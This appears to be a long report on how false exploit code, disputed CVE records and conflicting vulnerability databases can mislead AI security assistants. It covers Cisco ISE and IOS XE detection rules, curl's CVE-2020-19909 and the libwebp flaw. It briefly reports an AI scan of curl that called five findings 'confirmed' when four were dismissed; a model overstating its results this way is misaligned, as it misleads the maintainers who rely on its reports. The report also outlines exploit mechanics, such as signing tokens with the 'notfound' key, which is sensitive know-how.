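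Blocking React2Shell requests too late may not help at all. Black describes an exploit that changes the running web server so that it accepts commands at an address the attacker chooses. The attacker needs only one successful React2Shell request to do this, and later commands look like ordinary web traffic. This back door lasts until the server restarts, but other attackers wrote files to disk that could survive a restart. In the entry that GCVE reproduces, CISA accordingly tells administrators to look for signs of compromise after applying the fix.

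## Detection rules written from false exploit code for two Cisco products

Months before React2Shell, detection engineers at GreyNoise, a company that collects and labels internet attack traffic, had the same problem with exploit code for two Cisco products. *The PoC Pollution Problem* (h0wdy and hrbrmstr, 2025) describes two exploits the engineers found on consecutive days in July. Both targeted a different address on the server from the one in the published research. Each time, h0wdy noticed that something was wrong and checked with outside researchers. An AI assistant working from the same code might have written a detection rule straight away.

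### From exploit to rule

When GreyNoise's engineers hear about a flaw, they usually find a PoC, confirm that it works against vulnerable software, study the traffic it produces, write a detection rule, and test the rule for missed attacks and false alarms. The rule may run in Suricata, a program that inspects network traffic, or use Sigma, a common format for searching logs.

An assistant that writes a rule from retrieved PoC code alone, without running it, doesn't know whether the exploit works and has to guess what its traffic would look like. If it then tests the rule with the same PoC, the result is as uninformative as it was with the fake React2Shell exploit.

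CrowdSec, which makes a firewall and shares lists of attacking IP addresses, has an automated GitHub account that proposes rules with tests of this kind. Its rule for the flaw CVE-2024-3495 passes if the firewall answers the sample attack with a 403, the HTTP status code for a refused request. One of CrowdSec's React2Shell rules does include a comment warning that the company had no working exploit and that the rule "may or may not work as expected". An assistant that skips validation could add a similar comment.

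### The wrong address on Cisco ISE

Cisco's Identity Services Engine (ISE) decides which people and devices may join a company's network. h0wdy was working on a request for a detection rule for CVE-2025-20337, which lets an attacker run commands on ISE without logging in. h0wdy found GitHub exploits that named the closely related CVE-2025-20281. These exploits sent a user record to `/ers/sdk` with the attacker's command in its name field.

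The published research describes a different attack. In *CVE-2025-20281*, a post for Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, Gould (2025) reports sending requests to `/deployment-rpc/enableStrongSwanTunnel` that contained a list of strings in Java's own storage format, with the command in the first string. SonicWall places the flaw in the same function. A rule that looked for `/ers/sdk` and a user record would miss Gould's attack.

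The command in the GitHub PoC would probably have failed even at the right address, because it contained spaces. Gould found that ISE split his input at every space and used only the first piece, so he had to replace the spaces with a variable that the command shell turns back into spaces. After he published this, an assistant could have compared the two attacks and rejected the PoC without running it. h0wdy and hrbrmstr call the PoC "vibecoded", meaning that an AI wrote it, but they seem to be judging by its style. They confirmed their doubts with VulnCheck and don't report running the PoC against ISE.

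Nobody could have made that comparison in the first few weeks. A vulnerability tracker's page, *Cisco ISE and ISE-PIC Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, dates a Python PoC for the same programming interface to 27 June, two days after Cisco disclosed the flaw and four weeks before Gould's post. An exploit index's entry, *CVE-2025-20281*, labels what appears to be the same repository "WORKING POC", which would have given an assistant an apparently good reason to skip validation. The official CVE record is a better place to start, because the version now published by MITRE, which runs the CVE Program, links to Gould's post as a technical description.

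The CVE numbers also caused confusion. Gould describes two flaws in one function, which accepts harmful Java objects (unsafe deserialization) and lets an attacker insert shell commands. The inserted commands ran inside a container, but he escaped it because Cisco had given it too many privileges. h0wdy and hrbrmstr match CVE-2025-20281 to the deserialization flaw and CVE-2025-20337 to the container escape, and they credit VulnCheck with clearing up the confusion.

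Cisco's advisory contradicts the second match, between CVE-2025-20337 and the container escape. A repost of it, *Cisco Identity Services Engine Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution Vulnerabilities*, puts CVE-2025-20281 and CVE-2025-20337 under one heading and states that neither flaw depends on the other, whereas an attacker must get into a container before escaping it. Censys, an internet-scanning company, also describes CVE-2025-20337 as a flaw that a remote attacker can exploit without logging in. Gould treats the escape as a step in exploiting the command injection and gives it no number of its own. He and SonicWall both treat CVE-2025-20281 as the command injection, which would leave CVE-2025-20337 for the deserialization flaw. However, Cisco first gave both flaws the same number, and its shared description doesn't show which number belongs to which flaw.

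An assistant that accepted GreyNoise's matching of CVE numbers to flaws might write a rule for CVE-2025-20337 that searches network traffic for container-escape commands. That rule would miss Gould's final request because he encoded those commands. A rule that looks for the address both flaws share should catch attempts on either one, regardless of which CVE number belongs to which flaw.

The repost could also mislead an assistant about patching. Its summary lists no fixed release and states that workarounds exist, but the Cisco text on the same page announces software updates and states that there are no workarounds.

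### Three rules for one flaw in IOS XE

CVE-2025-20188 is a vulnerability in IOS XE, the operating system on much of Cisco's network equipment, and affects the controllers that manage wireless access points. To upload a file to a controller, a client needs a JSON Web Token, a short piece of text with a digital signature. *Cisco IOS XE WLC Arbitrary File Upload Vulnerability (CVE-2025-20188) Analysis* (Badawi, 2025), written for the security company Horizon3, explains that the controller checks the signature against a secret key stored in a file. If that file doesn't exist, the controller uses the word "notfound" as the key. An attacker can therefore sign a token with that word and upload a file with ".." in its name, which makes the controller save it outside the intended folder. Badawi used this to run his own commands.

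His exploit sent its uploads to `/ap_spec_rec/upload/`, but the request that GreyNoise captured went to `/aparchive/upload`. The second address also exists on the controller, and Badawi's post includes a configuration file that passes uploads to both addresses through the same two scripts. A human or AI reader could easily conclude that both were exploitable. Horizon3 told GreyNoise that the second address "doesn't work quite the same way" and that the uploaded file never arrives. The file would have been useless anyway, because its first line marks it as a Linux shell script but the rest consists of Cisco commands.

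An assistant could write at least three rules from this material:

```
FALSE-ADDRESS RULE
alert if someone uploads a file to /aparchive/upload

WORKING-ADDRESS RULE
alert if someone uploads a file to /ap_spec_rec/upload

CONDITION RULE
alert if someone uploads a file to any address
    and the filename contains ".."
    and the token's signature is valid for the key "notfound"
```

| Rule | Real attacks | Copies of the false PoC | Normal traffic |
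|---|---|---|---|
| False address | Misses Badawi's exploit | Flags them | Flags any genuine upload to that address |
| Working address | Flags Badawi's exploit, but misses one that uses another address | Misses them | Flags genuine uploads of spectral recordings |
| Condition | Flags both | Flags them if they use the "notfound" key | Should flag nothing, since genuine tokens use a random key |

These outcomes are inferred from Badawi's code and the captured request, not from testing the rules. The condition rule should also stay useful longest. *CVE-2025-20188* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists three affected features, so attackers may find upload addresses that neither exploit used. Some of the attempts the condition rule flags would fail, because a controller that has already created its key file rejects tokens signed with "notfound".

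The condition rule is harder to write because it has to calculate a signature instead of matching text. It also has to check both the cookie and the web address, since the controller accepts a token in either. An assistant that copied the token from GreyNoise's capture would produce a useless rule, because the token includes its expiry time, on 26 July 2025, and a new one would look different. All three rules need decrypted traffic, since the uploads travel over HTTPS.

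### How the wrong rule can look successful

The false-address rule would keep raising alerts as long as people kept running the false PoC. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests from copies of the false PoC in a month and 10 from the working exploit. The rule raises 1,000 alerts, each for a genuine attempt to exploit CVE-2025-20188, so it appears to catch 99% of the attempts with no false alarms. But it misses all 10 requests that could succeed, so the engineer won't see them in the alert log.

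Something similar may have happened with ISE. CrowdSec released a detection rule for CVE-2025-20281 on 13 August 2025, two weeks after GreyNoise's warning. CrowdSec's *Cisco Identity Services Engine Software* describes the attack as a request to `/ers/sdk` with a command in the name field, the same pattern as the false PoC. The page's references include Gould's post, which gives the other address, and a PoC from a GitHub collection. Another version of the page, CrowdSec's *Cisco Identity Services Engine Software* (2025), reports 222 IP addresses exploiting the flaw. If CrowdSec's rule matches the attack it describes, most or all of them were probably running copies of the false PoC.

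CrowdSec's *CVE-2025-20281* (2026) reports that a new spike began on 23 February 2026 and advises companies to search their logs for requests to `/ers/sdk`. A company that did so could find no such requests and wrongly conclude that nobody had attacked its server.

The dates partly support this reading. CISA listed the flaw as exploited on 28 July 2025, but CrowdSec dates its first sighting to 5 November on one page and 24 December on the other. A rule that missed the real attacks would cause such a delay, but the attacks may also never have reached CrowdSec's network. CrowdSec doesn't say whether a person or a language model wrote the rule.

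New copies of the PoC kept appearing. *Cisco ISE API 3.1 Command Injection* (indoushka, 2025) republished it in another programming language in December 2025, more than four months after GreyNoise's warning. The title names version 3.1, which Censys says is not affected. The script prints "Exploit attempt completed" whenever the server replies, even with an error page, and an agent could mistake this message for success.

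A rule based on a false PoC can still be of some use. Someone who sends a broken exploit may try a working one next, so there is a case for blocking the sender's address. But an assistant shouldn't tell the engineer that the rule protects the server.

h0wdy and hrbrmstr recommend starting from captured traffic instead of PoC code. This helps only if the captured attacks worked, and GreyNoise's own IOS XE capture was real traffic from an exploit that didn't. They also treat it as a warning sign when every PoC shares the same unusual pattern, but genuine exploits for one flaw will often share an unusual address too. Their advice to test each PoC quickly against vulnerable software is more useful, because it can tell the two apart.

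### Evaluations of model-written rules

Several recent studies measure how well language models write detection rules. *RuleForge* (Tiwari, Gentile and colleagues, 2026) describes the system closest to GreyNoise's workflow, an internal one at Amazon Web Services. It turns templates for the Nuclei scanner into rules that flag malicious web requests. A language model then judges whether each rule would miss attacks or raise false alarms. The judge had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen good rule above a randomly chosen bad one about 75% of the time. In production, the approach produced 67% fewer false positives than validation with synthetic tests alone.

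That is a large improvement, but a rule for a false address can have very few false positives and still miss every real attack. If the template were wrong, a judge comparing the rule with it would probably find that they matched.

Other systems start from recorded traffic. In *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (Yamamoto and Katsurai, 2026), a model read web requests, identified the vulnerable parameter (the part of the request that carries the attack), and described what to detect. Ordinary code then checked the description and turned it into a Suricata rule. In experiments on 281 real CVEs, the rules detected 81.5% of attacks and raised no false alarms on normal traffic from internet-connected devices. A rule focused on the vulnerable parameter should depend less on incidental details of one exploit, though a false PoC could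 still point the model to the wrong parameter.

*RuleAutoPilot* (Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) used 1,296 recordings of malware traffic. Its system checks that Suricata can load each rule, that the rule matches the recording it came from, and that it raises no alerts on harmless traffic. An agent tries to repair rules that fail. An F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken alerts, measured how closely the resulting alerts matched those of expert-written rules. The checks and repairs raised the score from 0.443 to 0.539. Most of the gain came from replaying the malware recording, while testing on harmless traffic cut the false-positive rate from 0.128% to 0.006%.

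Those tests used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. On a smaller set of 200 recordings, the same system scored 0.524 with that model and 0.656 with Claude Opus 5, a stronger model.

GreyNoise's IOS XE capture shows a limit of these checks. The false-address rule would load, match the capture and probably not trigger on harmless traffic from other networks, so it would pass all three. Rehman and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't prove that traffic is malicious. Their data largely avoid this problem because every recording came from malware and triggered at least one expert-written rule. An engineer with a single capture from a stranger's exploit doesn't have that evidence.

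A prompt can make the problem worse by assuming that the attack works. *GRIDAI* (2025) describes a group of agents that write and repair Suricata rules. The prompt for the rule-writing agent introduces its input as an attack and asks for all the vulnerabilities it exploits, which may make the model less likely to answer that the attack wouldn't work.

Two studies of Sigma rules rely more on the text of the rule. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) describes two models trained on examples derived from 3,635 open-source rules. The researchers scored new rules on syntax, field consistency, and the quality of the detection logic. Several of the models they compared wrote valid rules with weak logic, so an assistant shouldn't assume a rule is good because it loads without errors.

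*From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) presents AutoSigma, a system that writes detection rules from reports about attackers. One test checked whether different reports led to different rules. AutoSigma's rules varied with the reports, while ChatGPT's were often nearly the same whatever the report contained. This is a sensible way to detect generic rules, but a system that faithfully copied false reports into its rules would also do well on the test.

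None of these results comes from a test with deliberately false input, and none depends on whether the original attack worked against vulnerable software. As a simple first test, researchers could use the IOS XE case, giving a model GreyNoise's captured request with and without Badawi's post and checking which of the three rules it writes.

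## CVE-2020-19909 in curl and the meaning of disputed and rejected records

CVE-2020-19909 records a bug in curl, a program that transfers data over networks. Unlike the Cisco flaws that the false exploits claimed to target, this bug was not a vulnerability, according to curl's developers, who had examined it four years before the record appeared. The NVD nevertheless scored it 9.8 out of 10. MITRE has since marked the record as disputed but refused to withdraw it, so security assistants can still retrieve it.

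### How an old bug became a critical vulnerability

When a transfer fails, curl can wait and try again, and its `--retry-delay` option sets the wait in seconds. curl multiplies that number by 1,000 to get milliseconds. If the result is too large to store, it wraps around to a small number and curl retries too soon. In *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, gives the example of a delay of 18,446,744,073,709,552 seconds, or about 585 million years. On a 64-bit computer, the result exceeds the limit by 384, so curl waits 384 milliseconds. (Stenberg wrote 384 seconds, and a reader corrected him in a comment.) On Windows, a delay of about 25 days is enough to trigger the bug.

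The dates below come from curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023), the CVE Program's current record, *CVE-2020-19909* (2023), and the change history in the NVD's *CVE-2020-19909*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2019 | Jason Lee reports the bug; curl's security team decides it is not a vulnerability |
| 11 September 2019 | curl releases version 7.66.0 with a fix |
| 13 August 2020 | MITRE reserves the CVE number |
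| 22 August 2023 | MITRE publishes the record |
| 24 August 2023 | The NVD scores it 9.8 |
| 25 August 2023 | An email tells curl's developers that the record exists |
| 29 August 2023 | MITRE refuses to reject the record |
| 5 September 2023 | The NVD lowers the score to 3.3 |

The person who requested the number is still anonymous. Stenberg (2023) complained on curl's mailing list that he couldn't easily see even which CNA had assigned it. The current record lists MITRE, which acts as a "CNA of last resort" for software that no other CNA covers. MITRE accepts requests from people who find flaws if the supplier won't request a number or can't be contacted, and if MITRE considers the claim unique and valid. Under the CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, a CNA of last resort may save effort by not notifying suppliers that aren't CNAs. In 2023 curl was not a CNA, and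 nobody told its developers about the number.

MITRE may have been clearing a backlog when it published the curl record on 22 August 2023, though it rejected at least one old request that day. OpenCVE's *CVE-2020-19500* (2023) shows a number that MITRE had reserved on the same day in 2020 as the curl number. MITRE withdrew it because further investigation had shown "that it was not a security issue".

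The published record contained a one-sentence description and a link to the fix. In an email that Stenberg quotes in *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023), the NVD explained that its policy is to assume the worst case when information is missing, unclear or contradictory. It had assumed that an attacker could reach the bug over a network without logging in, read and change all the data, and shut the system down. For the revised score, it assumed that the attacker already has an account on the computer and can cause only a slight loss of availability.

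CVSS adds a score for impact to a score for ease of exploitation and rounds up. For CVE-2020-19909, the impact score fell from 5.9 to 1.4, and the exploitation score from 3.9 to 1.8. A 9.8 from the NVD can therefore mean either that its staff knew a flaw was severe or that they knew almost nothing about it. An assistant that receives only the number can't distinguish between these cases.

The lower score also has little support. According to Stenberg, the NVD justified it with links to Reddit discussions that, as far as he knew, no curl developer had joined. He did not check the new score closely because he objected to scoring the bug as a vulnerability at all.

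### Who decides whether a record is wrong

Someone who contests a record has to contact the CNA that issued it, or the "root" that supervises that CNA. If the dispute isn't settled there, it goes to a top-level root, whose decision is final. VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, says it marks an entry as disputed and adds the reasons if an objection is reasonable, and rejects the CVE if the entry is entirely wrong.

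A disputed record stays published, while a rejected one usually contains little more than a notice not to use it. We Speak CVE explains that a disputed tag can be temporary or indefinite. The CVE Board, which oversees the programme, has discussed permanently disputed records as an unsolved problem.

A record can be marked as disputed when it is first published. An earlier version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* allowed a CNA of last resort to publish a record with the tag when there was no demonstrable proof that a vulnerability existed. VulDB's *CNA Rules* dates the current version of the policy to July 2025.

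Stenberg had to ask MITRE to withdraw a record that MITRE itself had issued, because it is both a top-level root and a CNA of last resort. In a reply that Stenberg (2023) forwarded to the mailing list, MITRE mentioned "multiple perspectives" on whether the information was helpful. MITRE argued that the overflow was a genuine weakness and could cause a denial of service, because curl might retry much more often than the user had asked. It kept the record but marked it as disputed and added a note with the objections.

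Stenberg answered that several transfers in quick succession are not a denial of service, since every web browser makes them whenever someone visits a page. He has the better argument. MITRE's own record includes a note that the scenario is "not especially plausible", because it requires a user who meant to wait for weeks. Under the current CVE Program rules, CNAs are also not supposed to treat behavior without a security impact as a vulnerability. However, any loss of availability counts as an impact under those rules, so MITRE's reading is still possible, and changes to the rules don't apply to existing records.

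Under the same rules, CNAs should agree when a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability. That rule doesn't cover a supplier who denies that there is one. Stenberg's solution was to make curl a CNA, which gives it the first decision on reports about its own code.

In 2026, a bug reporter became the first person to challenge that arrangement, as Stenberg recounts in *a CVE dispute* (2026). The reporter had found a bug in how curl checks certificates, the files that prove a website's identity. If a user connected to a name that began with a dot, such as `.example.com`, curl could wrongly accept a certificate that didn't cover that name. The internet's normal address system doesn't allow such names, so an attacker would usually need access to the user's computer to make one work. curl fixed the bug in December 2025 but considered the risk too small for a CVE.

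The reporter appealed to MITRE, which contacted curl on 10 February 2026, asked for its reasons again in May and June, and ruled in curl's favor on 24 June. The certificate bug arguably had a better claim to a CVE than the retry delay did, since an attacker could in theory use it to impersonate a server. Yet only the retry delay has a record, probably because curl got to decide first on the certificate bug but not on the retry delay. An assistant that searches only for CVE numbers won't find the certificate bug.

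A supplier has the first say on a CVE record but can't veto it. CVE Board minutes from 7 January 2026 describe a case in which a vendor, itself a CNA, had received a researcher's report. A second CNA took the researcher's side, appealed to MITRE, and eventually published the record itself. The minutes don't name either organisation.

### Most rejected records were never public

Akhoundali and colleagues counted 17,236 rejected records among 332,590 CVE records as of 11 February 2026, or 5.2%. Very few of these are likely to be hoaxes. Records are rejected when someone reserves a number and doesn't use it, or when two CNAs assign numbers to the same flaw, as happened with React2Shell. A typical example is CVE-2020-1969, which MITRE rejected because the requester never connected it with any vulnerability (VulDB, 2021).

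The counts that runZero made in January 2026 show how seldom a rejection follows a public disagreement.

| Year in the CVE number | All rejected | Rejected before publication | Rejected after publication, without a dispute tag | Rejected after a dispute tag | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 603 | 517 | 69 | 17 | 126 |
| 2024 | 737 | 547 | 108 | 82 | 105 |
| 2025 | 1,648 | 1,545 | 85 | 18 | 120 |

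For 2025, 94% of the rejected CVE numbers had never been published. runZero attributes this mainly to housekeeping, such as a CNA reserving a number and then finding that the report is a duplicate or isn't a bug. It also concludes that a disputed tag is not a "death sentence". The data for 2023 and 2025 are consistent with that, but of the 187 records from 2024 that were either still disputed or had been rejected after a dispute, 82 (44%) had been rejected. An assistant that relies on an old copy of a disputed record may therefore be citing one that has since been rejected.

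A rejection can also be a mistake, as the CVE Program found with CVE-2024-21683, the flaw that a ransomware group was discussing.

### AI-written reports

Rejections before publication rose from 547 to 1,545, but runZero gives no evidence that AI-written bug reports caused the increase. People have documented that such reports waste time. According to CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop*, GitHub has tightened its requirements after receiving many AI-assisted reports that lacked a PoC or relied on unrealistic attacks. One of its engineers says that some companies have closed their bug-reporting programmes.

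curl's experience has been mixed. Stenberg told readers this spring that the flood of poor AI reports had eased considerably since March 2026. When he received the results of a scan of curl's code by Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and people who checked them dismissed four. Since curl assigns its own CVE numbers, those four had no easy way to become records. The heavy flow of reports has also uncovered real flaws. In June, Stenberg announced 18 new vulnerabilities with curl 8.21.0, more than in any earlier release.

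Projects that aren't CNAs have less protection. The CVE Board has discussed a growing number of low-quality or unconfirmed reports, including AI-assisted findings and reports that students submit for coursework. The minutes describe CVE as "attestation based", meaning that a record rests on somebody's claim, not on a test by the programme. Members suggested showing separately whether anyone had validated a vulnerability and whether anyone had disputed it. More than 700 people registered for a forum on AI and vulnerability discovery in July 2026, and the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) mention concern about the volume of reports.

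This makes it plausible that AI-written reports have produced bogus records, but neither CyberScoop nor the board's discussion identifies one. Bogus records don't require AI, since the requester of the curl record obtained its number in 2020 with a single sentence.

### Whether to keep doubtful records

Withdrawing a doubtful record can leave people knowing less. If a scanner flags CVE-2020-19909 on a server, an engineer can read in the record why many people consider the bug harmless and follow a link to Stenberg's post. If MITRE had rejected the record, it would probably look like the one for CVE-2020-19500, which doesn't name a product or describe a bug, and the engineer would have to find the explanation elsewhere.

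Readers who commented on Stenberg's first post argued that if only maintainers could request CVEs, some vendors would hide their flaws, and nobody could warn users about abandoned software. They added that a company that depends on hundreds of components can't read every project's changelog, so it needs a central database, even one with errors. In *Everything People Don't Get About CVEs*, Mill agrees that Stenberg's complaints are valid but thinks developers misunderstand how security staff rate and use the records.

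False alarms, on the other hand, create unnecessary work and can lead to harmful fixes. Stenberg estimates that libcurl, the library behind curl, has about 30 billion installations, so every curl CVE creates work for many security teams that the person who requested the number doesn't have to do. One commenter on his 2023 post had worked on a project whose users filed about 50 demands in four years because scanners had found CVEs in its components. None of the demands concerned an exploitable vulnerability. A commenter who works on the HAProxy load balancer had seen Linux distributors introduce vulnerabilities by adding unneeded fixes to old versions.

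Akhoundali and colleagues cite a survey in which 54% of participants wrongly believed that a flaw gets a CVE number only after somebody has verified it. A disputed tag is a reasonable compromise for readers who see and understand it, but much of the harm comes from copies of the record that omit the tag.

### What an assistant finds today

An assistant that looks up CVE-2020-19909 can reach four different accounts of it.

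| Source | Severity | Affected products | Sign of a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE Program | No CVSS score | "n/a" for curl; several Siemens controllers | A "disputed" tag in a separate field, and a note in the description |
| NVD | 3.3, with the old 9.8 rating in the page's history | curl 7.65.2 | The note; the word "DISPUTED" only in older text |
| OSV | 3.3 | curl 7.65.2 | The note |
| curl | Not a vulnerability | None | The whole page |

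The mistakes below are inferences from these pages, not results from testing a model. The easiest mistake is to repeat the severity score of 9.8. It stood for only 12 days, but Stenberg found many sites that had already copied it, and his own widely read post quotes it several times. The list of changes on the NVD's page still includes the settings that produced the score. An assistant given an unlabeled passage from that list could present the withdrawn score as current, and a company might then interrupt other work for an emergency update.

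The dispute is also easy to miss. The CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues* describes an older practice of putting "** DISPUTED **" at the start of the description, so any software that copied the text also copied the warning. The CVE Program now keeps the tag in its own field, and the current description no longer contains the word. OSV's *CVE-2020-19909* (2023) includes the note about the objections but not the tag, so a filter that searches for the word "disputed" would find nothing there. A model that received only the first sentence of the description would also miss the dispute, because that sentence reads like an ordinary account of a vulnerability.

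A newer problem is the official record's list of affected products, which names Siemens controllers but not curl. Since April 2026, suppliers have been able to add their own information to CVE records, as Siemens' *Increasing Vulnerability Transparency with Supplier-ADP* explains. In October, Siemens used this to list several industrial controllers as affected in versions before 3.1.5, presumably because their software includes an old copy of curl. An assistant could tell a factory that its controllers have a confirmed vulnerability, although Siemens' entry doesn't settle the dispute over whether the bug is a vulnerability.

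When a CVE record has been rejected, a model may invent the missing details. For example, an engineer might ask how to patch CVE-2020-19500 after seeing it in an old report or a phishing email. The official entry gives only the reason it was withdrawn. A model that treats every CVE number as having an affected product and a fix may make up both, or take them from the record of a CVE with a similar number.

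An assistant that looks up a CVE number may find false information on GitHub. Akhoundali and colleagues found exploit repositories there for 51 CVE numbers with rejected records and another 359 with no record in the CVE Program's data. Some of those 359 may belong to real flaws whose records are late, and others may be typing errors. For many of these 410 numbers, a stranger's README could be the most detailed description the assistant finds. The assistant should tell the engineer that the number has no valid official record and present anything from the README as an unconfirmed claim.

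## The libwebp flaw and records that disagree

In the curl case, databases repeated one doubtful record about a bug that curl's developers considered harmless. In September 2023, databases described a real flaw in libwebp, an image library that many programs include. Attackers were already exploiting it. The records all confirm the flaw but list different software as affected, so an assistant's answer depends on which record it reads.

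The libwebp library handles the WebP image format. Lossless WebP files use Huffman codes, which represent common values with short strings of bits. To decode them, libwebp builds lookup tables in a block of memory whose size comes from a precomputed list. The list allowed for a first level of tables, covering codes of up to 8 bits, but not for the second level that longer codes need. Since libwebp accepts codes of up to 15 bits, a specially made image could make it write past the end of the block. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-4863* warns that an attacker could use this to crash a program or run code in it.

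### One flaw, two CVE numbers

Google's Chrome team, a CNA, published CVE-2023-4863 on 12 September 2023. The next day, CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities under the product name "Chromium WebP", after the open-source browser Chrome is based on. CISA noted in the entry that the flaw could affect other applications, which Linux distributions already knew. A changelog from Ubuntu (2023) shows that its staff prepared a patch for libwebp itself on 13 September.

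On 25 September, Google published a second record, CVE-2023-5129, for the same bug through a different CNA. It listed libwebp as the product, with affected versions from 0.5.0 up to but not including 1.3.2, and explained the mistake in the table sizes. On the oss-security mailing list, Solar Designer (2023) wrote that the new description "looks like what the original's should have been". Salvatore Bonaccorso (2023) had asked the CNAs to clarify which record should stand, and on 28 September he reported that CVE-2023-5129 had been rejected as a duplicate. The remaining record now lists both Chrome and libwebp, but it still doesn't explain the bug or give the first affected version.

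As with React2Shell's second number, the rejection applied to the CVE number, not the severity of the flaw. Copies of the rejected record differ widely. Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-5129* (2023) replaces the description with the rejection notice and points to the first number. Averlon's *CVE-2023-5129* prints the same notice below a "Critical" rating and a score of 10. GitHub's unreviewed advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-HHRH-69HC-FGG7* (2023), still has its text of 25 September 2023. It includes the severity settings for a score of 10, lists no affected packages and doesn't mention the rejection.

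An assistant asked about CVE-2023-5129 could therefore report a maximum-severity flaw without identifying the affected product, or dismiss the flaw even though attackers have exploited it. The correct answer is that CVE-2023-5129 is another name for CVE-2023-4863. Software can find this link in OSV, whose entries list the two numbers as aliases.

### Five records and one desktop application

Suppose an engineer asks whether the flaw affects a desktop chat program that their company runs on fully updated Debian 12 computers. The program is built on version 25.5.0 of Electron, a framework that packages a web application with its own copy of Chromium's engine. The program is affected, because Electron 25 contained the flawed code until version 25.8.1.

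An assistant might look at the CNA's record, which GCVE reproduces as *CVE-2023-4863* (2023), or the NVD's, which GCVE reproduces as *FKIE_CVE-2023-4863* (2023). It might also find GitHub's reviewed advisory, which OSV republishes as *GHSA-j7hp-h8jx-5ppr* (2023), or the record OSV converts from official data and publishes as *CVE-2023-4863* (2023). On a Debian computer, Debian's *CVE-2023-4863* is another obvious choice.

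| Source | Products named | Affected range | Fixed version | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNA | Chrome, libwebp | Starts and ends at the fixed version | Chrome 116.0.5845.187, libwebp 1.3.2 | "Critical" on Chromium's scale; CISA adds 8.8 |
| NVD | Chrome, libwebp, Firefox, Thunderbird, Edge, Teams and others | libwebp before 1.3.2; all of Debian 10, 11 and 12 | libwebp 1.3.2; none for Debian | 8.8 |
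| GitHub | Electron, Pillow, SkiaSharp, Magick.NET and others | Electron 25.0.0 to before 25.8.1, with separate ranges for other series | Electron 25.8.1 | High, 8.8 |
| OSV conversion | libwebp | All code before the fix, plus a list of versions that includes 1.3.2 | libwebp 1.3.2 | 8.8 |
| Debian | libwebp, Chromium, Firefox, Thunderbird | In Debian 12, libwebp before 1.2.4-0.2+deb12u1 | 1.2.4-0.2+deb12u1 | No score; "unimportant" for Chromium |

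The answers below are inferences from these entries, not results from testing a model.

| Source | What an assistant might answer | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| CNA | "Only if it contains libwebp" | Yes, but the engineer must find out what it contains |
| NVD | "No, the list doesn't include Electron" | No |
| GitHub | "Yes, move to Electron 25.8.1" | Yes |
| OSV conversion | "Yes, if it contains libwebp older than 1.3.2" | Yes, but with the same gap |
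| Debian | "No, you have the fixed libwebp" | No, because Electron has its own copy |

Much of this disagreement arises because the records cover different software. Debian's page covers the software that Debian packages, and it is correct about that software. GitHub's advisory covers packages that programmers install from public registries, so it includes Electron but doesn't list libwebp as an affected package. Neither is meant to list every program that contains the code. The web version of OSV's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023) links to 90 further advisories from Linux distributors and other suppliers, but these don't cover applications that companies wrote for their own use.

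GitHub's answer would also fail if the chat program used Electron 23. The advisory has ranges for series 22, 24, 25, 26 and 27 but not 23. The Electron project had probably stopped supporting that series and so never released a fix for it. An assistant that checked the version against the ranges would find no match and could report that the program was safe, even though the program would need to move to a newer series.

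A correct entry can also mislead. Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023) marks the Chromium package in recent releases as "not vulnerable" because the code is not present. According to a note, the package is only a script that installs Chromium as a "snap", a separate kind of package, so the browser could still be vulnerable if the snap was out of date. An assistant that received the status without the note would probably tell the engineer that Chromium on Ubuntu was safe.

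The five records are also less independent than they look, because the CNA, the NVD, OSV's conversion, Debian and Ubuntu all print the same one-sentence description. It places the flaw in "Google Chrome prior to 116.0.5845.187 and libwebp 1.3.2". The words "prior to" must apply to both products, but a reader could easily conclude that libwebp 1.3.2 is vulnerable. An assistant that misread the sentence this way might treat its appearance on five sites as independent confirmation.

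### Fixes that keep an old version number

Linux distributions often repair an old version of a program instead of replacing it with a new one. This practice, called backporting, spares users from unrelated changes that could break their systems. It also means the version number in an official CVE record may not apply to the copy on a user's computer.

Debian 12 shipped libwebp as package version 1.2.4-0.2, where 1.2.4 is the library's own version and "-0.2" is Debian's revision of the package. OSV's *DSA-5497-1* (2023) lists that package as affected and 1.2.4-0.2+deb12u1 as fixed. The suffix "+deb12u1" marks the package's first update for Debian 12. Debian added the patch without changing the library's version number.

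An assistant that relied only on the official record would compare 1.2.4 with 1.3.2 and conclude that the computer was still vulnerable. An agent might then download libwebp 1.3.2 and install it by hand. That wouldn't fix the chat program, which doesn't use the system's copy, and it would leave the company with a second copy of the library that Debian's updates don't maintain.

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake. If it has seen "1.2.4" next to "fixed" on Debian's page, it could wrongly conclude that a program containing its own unpatched libwebp 1.2.4 is safe. The assistant needs to know the complete package version and who built the package.

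| Where the library came from | Fixed version |
|---|---|
| libwebp project | 1.3.2 |
| Debian 12 | 1.2.4-0.2+deb12u1 |
| Debian 11 | 0.6.1-2.1+deb11u2 |
| Ubuntu 23.04 | 1.2.4-0.1ubuntu0.23.04.2 |
| Ubuntu 20.04 | 0.6.1-2ubuntu0.20.04.3 |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 | 1.0.0-8.el8_8.1 |

Even complete package versions are comparable only within one release of one distribution. Ubuntu 23.04's fixed package, 1.2.4-0.1ubuntu0.23.04.2, sorts below Debian 12's vulnerable one, 1.2.4-0.2. An assistant that applied Debian's cut-off to an Ubuntu computer would report a flaw that Ubuntu had already fixed.

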